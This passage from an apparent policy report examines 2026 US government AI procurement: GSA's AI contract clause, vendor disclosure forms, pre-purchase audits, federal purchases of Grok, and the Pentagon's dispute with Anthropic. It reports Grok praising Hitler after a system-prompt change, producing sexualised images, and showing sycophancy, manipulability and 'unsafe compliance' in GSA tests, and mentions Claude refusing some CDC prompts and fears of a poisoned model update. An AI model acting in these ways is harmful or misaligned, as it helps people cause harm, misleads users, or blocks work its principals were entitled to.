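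Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate themselves. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet in March 2026 Hickok wrote that the administration had not imposed any, even after a coalition of civil society groups complained about Grok.

### GSA's clause in three versions

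In 2026, GSA wrote a standard AI clause (552.239-7001) for the contracts that agencies share. It released the first draft on 6 March and initially allowed two weeks for comments, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). A second draft followed on 17 June, and GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, effective 19 October. Mondaq (2026) and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describe how far the agency retreated during the drafting.

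| Subject | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Ban on any component from a non-US entity | No ban | No ban, but some terms on foreign control |
| Scope | All contracts for AI | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Contracts in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the model neutral and truthful | A duty to ensure that it is neutral and truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
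| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours, even if only suspected | Report within 72 hours if any company handling government data is affected | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set for each contract | Capped at 25% of the order |

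The March ban was the broadest origin-based restriction in any of these rules. It would have excluded Mistral as well as DeepSeek, and American products with even one foreign AI component. In June GSA replaced it with screening for the risks of foreign ownership. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the change.

The September clause still contains terms on foreign control, which contractors must generally pass on to their subcontractors. The exception is for "fully open" models, whose developers have published the code and training data as well as the weights. DeepSeek's models don't qualify because the company publishes only their weights.

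GSA's June draft made the neutrality duty stricter and listed ways a supplier might introduce bias, such as through training data and the hidden instructions that developers give their models. The final version is weaker. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts, and the final wording comes close to that. GSA also removed most references to the "Unbiased AI Principles", but M-26-04 remains in force, so an agency's own terms may still include them.

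One provision of the March draft could have made models less safe. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Anthropic had refused similar terms at the Pentagon. The draft didn't require suppliers to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have remained. But suppliers would probably have had to remove separate filters, such as one that blocks questions about nerve agents, at least for government users.

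The June draft narrowed the licence, but Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* still warned of significant consequences for contractors whose suppliers build safety policies into their models.

Most of the final clause is about data. A supplier may not use government data to train or improve models for anyone else without permission. It must let agencies export their data in standard formats so they can move to a competitor. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the data and anything it built from the data for the government, including the weights of specially trained models (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026).

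Suppliers must also give 30 days' notice before they add or replace a model. If a developer withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning of it.

The incident rule covers little beyond threats to government data. It wouldn't have covered the sexualised images that Grok produced in January 2026, and it wouldn't cover a chatbot that helped a stranger plan a cyberattack on a private company.

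Two terms relate more closely to safety. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's "safety guardrails". This would alert an agency if a developer had quietly loosened its filters, but the term requires only a report and doesn't prohibit the change. The government may also run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness at any time. An agency could test how well Grok or any other model resists malicious instructions, and suspend the model if it did badly.

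But GSA hasn't set a minimum score or promised to run any tests. Under the June draft, GSA had to reveal its methods to a supplier only if it took action against that supplier for bias. Keeping a test secret stops developers from training their models to pass it, but it also leaves them guessing what to improve. The change to the suspension rule adds to their uncertainty. The March and June drafts implied that a supplier could return once it had dealt with the fault. The final clause, as Will quotes it, lets the government suspend a model "at any time" and gives no such assurance.

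The clause also focuses on companies that hold government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA now requires contractors to pass the terms on only to subcontractors that handle such data. This makes sense for privacy but less so for safety, because a developer can build a dangerous model without handling the government's data.

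GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

### Local governments and the questions they ask

American cities and counties also buy AI, usually with fewer experts to help them. In 2023 some of them formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector members. It publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Vendors post their answers in a public registry. In practice, they have to complete the form before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

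Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. They collected 39 completed FactSheets, and two reviewers scored them for how much they disclosed, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive). They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in all.

The vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on that question. They were much worse at providing the evidence a careful buyer would want. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 gave no results, and 18 of those named or described a measure without giving a number. One vendor that gave a figure claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None had used a publicly available dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare one product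 with another.

The interviews help explain this. Vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise, especially since anyone can search the registry. They worried that competitors would read their answers or obtain them through public records requests. Many also build their products on another company's model and don't know how that company trained or tested it. If a city asks whether the model behind a permit chatbot is safe, the vendor may therefore be unable to find out.

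These numbers can't be applied directly to the leading AI developers. The vendors interviewed had at most 200 staff, one was a single person, and all had some connection to the coalition or its buyers. A large developer has more to report and more people to write it up. But Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that other schemes that rely on companies' own reports have similar weaknesses. M-26-04 seems likely to have them, because it relies on documents whose content the vendor largely decides, and OMB admits that a reseller can provide only what the developer is willing to share. The threat of termination or a lawsuit may make federal vendors more honest, but it gives them less reason to be thorough, since they can stay out of trouble by saying little.

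The FactSheet is still useful because officials can use vague answers to decide what to ask next. Some interviewees also said vendors disclosed more once they trusted the agency. Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to treat the form as the start of a conversation and to rely on audits, trials and testing for the assessment itself.

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026), the European researchers Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues suggest a firmer approach, in which a public buyer turns a broad principle into three kinds of contract term. For human oversight, a buyer might require that staff can override every recommendation, give a higher score to the bidder whose override is easiest to use, and have staff try it out before accepting the system. The proposal is an untested concept, and it deals with how people work with AI rather than with dangerous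 capabilities. But the same method would suit dangerous capabilities too. A buyer could require results from tests on hacking and biological weapons, favour the model that best resists malicious instructions, and run its own attacks on the model before paying for it.

No rule described so far does this:

| Rule | Dangerous-capability tests | Published safety framework | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
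| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Not required | Not required | Independent evaluation, according to Hickok |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Not required, though a model card may include them | Not required | Not required |
| GSA clause (September 2026) | Not required, though the government may run safety tests | Not required | Not required, though contractors may use audits to show they vetted subcontractors |
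| GovAI FactSheet | Not required | Asks about the vendor's responsible AI strategy | Asks whether there has been an independent evaluation |

The EU's AI Act, which applies to private sales as well as government purchases, requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. A narrower New York City law specifies how companies must audit certain AI tools for bias, including which measure they must use, so a vendor can't comply just by claiming "high accuracy".

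### Requiring an audit before purchase

Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require an independent audit before they buy advanced AI for high-stakes work, such as health care or defence. The government would specify which risks the audit must cover, how much assurance it must provide and what accreditation the auditors need. Suppose a military hospital wanted a model to help its doctors. The developer would first have to let accredited auditors see confidential test results, question its staff and check whether it follows its own safety policies. The hospital would receive the auditors' conclusions without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

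Safety terms in purchasing rules would address the main weakness of the FactSheet and the model card, which is that the vendor decides what to reveal. A developer that had skipped its dangerous-capability tests could no longer leave them out of the card. The terms would also make the second condition for market discipline easier to meet, since officials would have to consider safety whether or not they cared about it. A developer that failed to meet the terms would know what to fix before it applied again.

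The proposal's supporters have doubts about it too. Some developers don't sell to governments, so they could avoid the audit. Brundage and colleagues also don't expect purchasing rules alone to deal with the risks of advanced AI. There may be too few qualified auditors, and if governments demand more audits than the profession can carry out well, auditors will be less thorough. Strict standards could turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones would let developers shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers also change their models so often that some of an audit's findings may be out of date within days or weeks.

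Another limit, especially relevant to challengers, is that Brundage and colleagues concentrate on models whose weights remain private. An auditor could examine how DeepSeek trained and tested a model before releasing it, but not what users do to its safeguards after downloading it. The proposal also assumes a largely Western setting, and its supporters acknowledge that it would be harder to apply in China.

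### How strong a lever is government purchasing?

Crowell & Moring describe the US government as the world's largest buyer of goods and services, whose demands can shape how companies design their products. If a developer improves a model's safeguards to win a federal contract and sells the same model to everyone, all its customers benefit. But developers can make a separate version for government. Hickok points out that the public doesn't know what these versions contain, and a developer could confine any improvements to them.

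Developers might not miss these contracts much, because the prices are so low. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and OpenAI charged $1. On a 42-cent order, GSA's 25% cap would limit removal costs to about ten cents. Developers presumably accept these terms because they hope to charge more later and because a government contract reassures other customers. Those hopes may give the government some influence, but it has less than its size suggests, and it has none over a developer that never wanted its business.

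Verification is a more practical problem. GSA has the right to test models, but this has no effect until someone runs the tests. To get evidence that doesn't come from the vendor, the agency could hire the necessary experts or ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has already tested DeepSeek's models for resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks. Until then, officials will mostly rely on model cards without knowing whether they are complete.

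Contractors have complained about the cost. PSC told GSA that the June draft imposed disproportionate compliance burdens and duties that were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A small company that builds a product on a downloaded model has no contract with the developer and can't make it answer questions. GSA has since removed some of the burden by exempting incidental uses of AI and accepting security reports that suppliers have already filed elsewhere. An audit requirement would cost far more. Brundage and colleagues would impose it on the developers of the most advanced models, who can afford it. That seems right, because if each reseller had to commission its own audit, only the largest could stay in the market.

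The hardest objection to answer is that a president can rewrite purchasing rules without Congress, so they can change with each election and sometimes more often. The Biden administration issued its memorandum on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it about a year later. The Trump administration also took down the published list of agencies' AI uses. It kept the requirement to publish such a list every year but missed its own deadline in November 2025. M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. A developer deciding whether to spend two years on better safeguards can't count on the government still wanting them when they're finished.

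For the same reason, a future administration could add safety conditions quickly. It wouldn't need a new rule to start testing models for safety under GSA's clause, or to give safer bidders a higher score under M-26-04. A statute would be a more reliable incentive, because developers could expect it to outlast the administration that signed it.

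## Grok in US government purchasing

xAI is an American company, so an agency that turns Grok down can't be objecting to its country of origin. It also has some of the lowest safety grades in the industry, and it went through two public scandals between July 2025 and January 2026. If federal buyers put pressure on any domestic challenger because of its conduct, it should be this one.

Some officials delayed one agreement and kept Grok off one government platform. But the government still bought Grok, and it ended up on military networks and in a chatbot meant for the whole American public.

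### Two scandals

Government reviewers had doubts about Grok before either scandal. In November 2024 the National Security Agency examined several language models in a classified review. It found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The Pentagon's AI office under President Biden also declined to pursue Grok. The office's concerns included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its flaws.

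In early July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler in its replies on X, Musk's social network. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish surnames. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* explains that xAI had apparently added a line to Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. The company removed the line, apologised and blamed an update to its code.

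Outsiders had little evidence to judge whether this was a one-off. By that August, industry experts had called xAI's refusal to release any safety testing of Grok "reckless", according to Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*. xAI has since published some results, including in its Grok 4.1 model card.

The second scandal began in late December 2025, when X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs and it often did. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) cites an early estimate of about one such image a minute. The later estimate of three million in under two weeks is roughly 150 a minute or more, though the two estimates may count different kinds of image. In January Musk announced that only paying customers would be able to use the image tools. State attorneys general and US allies opened investigations.

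### What the government bought

| Date | Purchase or use | What had come out about Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon awards xAI a contract worth up to $200 million | Posts praising Hitler, days earlier |
| 25 September 2025 | GSA offers Grok to agencies at 42 cents each | Hundreds of thousands of private chats found through Google in August |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon says Grok will join GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff | Sexualised images, starting that month |
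| February 2026 | The Pentagon agrees to use Grok in classified systems | Researchers' estimate of three million sexualised images |
| May 2026 | xAI is one of seven companies to deploy on classified networks | Leaked warnings from federal reviewers |
| August and September 2026 | Grok goes live on GenAI.mil, then on America.gov | An F in July's *AI Safety Index* |

xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won Pentagon contracts of the same size in July 2025. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) noted that xAI was then "most recently in the news when its chatbot praised Hitler". A former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the group. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, cites the NBC story in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and questions how xAI came to be included.

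GSA took longer. Its leaders were keen on Grok before the July scandal. When staff asked if they were sure, the answer was "we gotta have Grok", one employee told Wired, according to The Independent. GSA added Grok to its main catalogue and planned to offer it across government at a discount, as it had with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Just before the announcement, staff were told to remove Grok. Two employees blamed the antisemitic posts, but the official reason is unclear, according to Futurism. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* notes that Musk had also clashed with President Trump by then. Politics may therefore have contributed to the delay.

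The later deals reached many more people. GenAI.mil serves more than three million military members, civilian staff and contractors, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). America.gov, which answers the public's questions about federal services, runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. TVN24's *Biały Dom uruchamia rządowego chatbota* reports that Joe Gebbia, the official who identified the two models, also sits on the board of Tesla, which Musk runs and which owns a stake in xAI's successor company. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Gebbia chose Grok.

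### What an agency commits to

The September 2025 agreement mainly fixes the price of Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast until March 2027, though GSA (2025) says xAI will also provide engineers and introductory training. It does not require any agency to order Grok. If the Forest Service wanted a chatbot, it could choose ChatGPT instead, and it would still have to place its own order and carry out whatever checks OMB requires.

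The agreement also doesn't certify that Grok is secure enough for every task. It offers an "upgrade path" to versions that align with FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services. When Reuters looked into federal use of Grok in May 2026, xAI had only recently begun to seek FedRAMP High, the approval for sensitive work. Even that approval would mainly cover data protection rather than what the model will help people do.

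On paper, the deal binds only xAI, which has committed to a price, although Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) calls it a long-term federal commitment. GSA could presumably withdraw Grok with little loss to anyone. Agencies may become committed later, if their staff grow so used to a cheap model that it is hard to give up. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* says this is the aim of such pricing.

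The agreement also predates M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on truthful and neutral models, so it falls under the exception for existing contracts that Hickok criticises.

### Three letters to the White House

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, led a coalition of some 30 organisations that wrote three times to Russell Vought, the director of OMB.

| Letter | Main requests | Rules invoked | What followed |
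|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | Prohibit Grok throughout the federal government | Executive Order 14319 (misnumbered 14099), M-25-21 and M-25-22 | GSA signed its agreement four weeks later |
| 29 October 2025 | Suspend Grok until the government determines whether it complies, and publish all safety tests | The same | The Pentagon announced in December that Grok would join GenAI.mil |
| 2 February 2026 | Suspend Grok, investigate how it gained approval, and state the legal basis for keeping it | The same, and the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on intimate images | The Pentagon agreed to classified use about three weeks later |

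Neither follow-up letter mentions a reply from OMB, and the third complains that OMB had still not told agencies to stop using Grok.

Most of the groups oppose much of what Trump does, as Axios observed, yet they relied on his order against "woke" AI because no federal purchasing rule requires a model to resist dangerous requests. They argued that a chatbot that praises Hitler is neither truthful nor neutral. They had some success in the Senate, where Senator Jacky Rosen put examples of Grok's antisemitism to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and he answered that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". The second letter treats this as an admission that Grok breaks the order. But Kratsios was talking about particular outputs, and he didn't say that the government should stop buying the model.

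The other main argument was that M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. This argument is stronger against some uses than others. An agency that lets staff draft memos with Grok could reply that it had dealt with the image problem by switching off the image tools. It would have more trouble answering the concern that the model is easy to manipulate, since that weakness could affect almost any task. The groups had a stronger case when they asked for the test results, because without them nobody outside government could tell whether agencies had reduced the risks.

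### What the government's own testers found

GSA tested Grok. In August 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said his team tried each model with no system prompt, with a normal one, and with one designed to bring out bad behaviour. This was sensible because a line in the system prompt had apparently set off Grok's July posts. A safety board would then judge whether the whole family of models met its standards.

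The team tried to reproduce the July outputs in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for systematic bias, and investigated the cause. Before the agreement, GSA's data office concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines, an official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

A later GSA report was much less favourable. According to The Wall Street Journal, which obtained its findings in February 2026, Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to do what users asked when it had no extra safeguards. Futurism reported that GSA's reviewers also thought it too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. People who had reviewed Grok in government said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone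 corrupts the data a model relies on.

The two findings may be compatible. A model can pass a test for antisemitic output and still help with requests it should refuse. GSA may also have taken into account safeguards that agencies would add themselves. The public can't check either explanation, because most of what it knows about both rounds of testing comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

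GSA kept Grok in the catalogue, and Josh Gruenbaum, who runs its purchasing arm, said the agency had followed its established procedures. But it left Grok off USAi, its own platform for trying out different models, largely because of safety concerns. In early 2026 officials received instructions to put xAI's logo on the platform, although nobody could use Grok there. GSA may have treated the catalogue and USAi differently because it would have had to answer for anything that went wrong on USAi, whereas buyers are responsible for what they choose from the catalogue.

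The Pentagon's responsible-AI team sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, stepped down in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. In March 2026, Warren asked Hegseth whether the department had made xAI fix the problems that GSA and the NSA had found, and whether it had tested Grok the way it normally tests what it buys.

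Grok has since cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. This reduces some of the worry about leaks but doesn't establish whether the model complies too readily.

### The case for buying Grok

The official reasons for buying Grok are mostly capability and national competition. The Pentagon said its July 2025 awards would bring in "the best US-based frontier AI talent", according to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI*. Gruenbaum linked the GSA agreement to winning the global AI race, and Musk claimed that xAI had the most capable models in the world. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, doubted in early 2026 that Grok matched Claude in everything the military needed.

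A better reason to buy Grok is that the government needs several suppliers. An agency that depends on a single developer is vulnerable if the price rises, the service fails or the two have a dispute, as happened to the military, which had relied on Claude, with Anthropic. Grok was an obvious alternative because neither Google nor OpenAI had approval for classified work in February 2026. xAI also gained from setting fewer limits on its customer, having accepted the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses. Officials hoped the deal would put pressure on Anthropic, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used in Classified*.

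Having several suppliers could even strengthen pressure on developers over their conduct. A buyer with three good models can drop the one that does worst in safety tests, which is impractical for a buyer with only one. But the case for having several suppliers doesn't justify keeping any particular one. By May 2026 the Pentagon had seven companies on its classified networks, so it could presumably have dropped one and still had enough suppliers.

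Some officials also value Grok because they found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Its weaknesses may suit it to this task.

The last argument is that the government doesn't use the same Grok as the public. xAI promised the Pentagon "government-optimized foundation models" for classified work, according to Blaze Media's *Elon Musk's xAI inks new deal with War Department*. If Particle.news' brief digest of press reports, *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, is right, xAI also told the White House in early 2026 that it had a separate government platform and was working on safety fixes.

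This argument has some merit. An agency can write its own system prompt, so it doesn't have to inherit a bad instruction from the version on X, and it doesn't need a tool that edits photographs of strangers. Both scandals might have been impossible on a well-configured government system. The argument is less convincing as a reply to GSA's report, which was about how the model behaves without added safeguards. If a government version relies on added safeguards, someone has to check that they work and that users can't get around them with prompts. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon seems to have published such a check.

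### How far safety concerns held Grok back

No agency seems to have announced that it refused Grok on safety grounds. The NSA's review made some parts of the Pentagon wary of Grok, and GSA kept it off USAi. In spring 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok hadn't met the department's requirements, according to a Reuters source. The source didn't say which requirements, so they may not have concerned safety.

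Federal staff hardly use Grok, at least outside the military. Reuters went through the government's inventory of AI uses for 2025 and found more than 400 that named a vendor. Of these, 234 involved OpenAI's technology, 33 involved Google's, 26 involved Claude and three involved Grok. Those three were limited tests or pilots at a national laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, and many agencies left the vendor's name blank, so the true number of Grok uses is probably higher. But a source told Reuters that many Pentagon staff also preferred other companies' tools, and that engineers at the Pentagon's research agency generally avoided Grok, in part because it was "just not the best model out there".

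xAI has lost federal business, but mostly for reasons other than safety concerns. A developer told that its model isn't good enough will work on capability, and may even cut safety work to do it faster.

The delay in summer 2025 comes closest to market discipline. If the July posts did cause it, xAI lost a deal because of its model's behaviour and regained it after GSA's tests, so better conduct would have been rewarded. But the tests seem to have concentrated on that recent, embarrassing failure, and three months after the agreement Grok was producing sexualised images of children. xAI does not appear to have lost any federal contracts over that much larger scandal.

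Government testers have found both Grok and DeepSeek's models too easy to manipulate, yet civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products while Grok helps run the government's public chatbot. Concern about Chinese law justifies some of this difference in treatment, but it does not justify ignoring the weaknesses the models share.

The reviewers who found problems with Grok could only advise, and the officials with the power to act wanted Grok. Ed Forst, the head of GSA, heard the concerns and reportedly took them to the White House, yet Grok stayed in the catalogue. Conduct-based pressure depends on the buyer being willing to go without the product. Leaders who have already decided they want it treat an unfavourable test result as a problem to manage rather than a reason not to buy, especially if they don't have to publish the result or explain why they overrode it.

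Those leaders may soon have to explain themselves more. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a defence-technology newsletter. The newsletter quotes a former congressional investigator who expects inquiries into no-bid contracts and AI policy, though she doesn't mention xAI. The new Congress begins in January 2027, two months before the GSA agreement expires. GSA could make publication of Grok's test results a condition of renewal, which the coalition has asked for since October 2025.

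## The exclusion of Anthropic over its usage restrictions

In February 2026, the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems and threatened to exclude Anthropic, the developer with the best safety grades in the industry. The Pentagon had already cleared the American company's models for sensitive work. The two sides disagreed about who decides what the military may do with Claude.

### How the dispute began

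US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy let the military do more than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

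In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that existing law wasn't written with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

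At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

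Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

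Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act for 2011 | FASCSA, 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final term in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
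| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

### The California ruling on "adversary"

Section 3252 allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert acts such as planting malicious code, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

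The government's evidence came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with detailed evidence that it can't change a model, shut it down or see what users type once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government didn't dispute this, but argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

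Lin noted in her order that many software suppliers could do the same if they wanted to. Anthropic differed only in that it had questioned the Pentagon and criticised its terms in public. She didn't think this could make a company an adversary.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, which treated Anthropic as a potential saboteur, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

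The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin gave weight to the punishment coming the day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth had already set that day as the deadline before Amodei made the statement, so the timing fits either explanation. Michael's memo is stronger evidence because he gave the company's public conduct as one of his reasons.

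The government also lost on procedure. It hadn't given Anthropic notice or a chance to respond, and its records contained no discussion of milder measures. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin blocked all of the government's measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling on "manipulate"

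Section 4713 lets a single agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases without involving the interagency council behind the orders against DeepSeek. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend its designation under that section while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges refused in April. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

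The case depended on the meaning of the last item in the statute's list of threats. The list names sabotage, "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions, and data extraction, and ends with "or otherwise manipulate", according to the National Law Review. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed and read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks.

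Motive therefore didn't matter. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that it was a "certainty", not just a risk, that the company would manipulate Claude, as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority considered its ruling compatible with Lin's interpretation of section 3252, because "adversary" implies hostility and "any person" doesn't.

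The two courts contradict each other on retaliation, however. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. They noted that the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's safety advocacy and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin had treated the continued negotiations as a sign that the government never really feared sabotage.

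The California record and Katsas's account also seem to differ on whether Anthropic could enforce its usage restrictions. In the California record, the military usage policy is only a contractual promise, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both statements could be true if Anthropic can't change a deployed model but could train the next one to refuse prohibited uses.

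The majority pointed out that Claude had already refused tasks for government users. The California record describes one such case from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

The majority also accepted that no milder measure would have been enough. It reasoned that the Pentagon could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, and that ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much.

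Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts, because a general phrase at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the items before it. She warned that a broader reading would let the government label any contractor a security threat for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

The text partly supports the majority, because "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list. But the definition is extremely broad, since every developer arranges how its product works. The National Law Review suggests that it could cover a software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

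### What remains in force

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing before the full court, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

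For now, the section 4713 designation stands, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal her ruling, but a later alert in the National Law Review reported no further action in that case.

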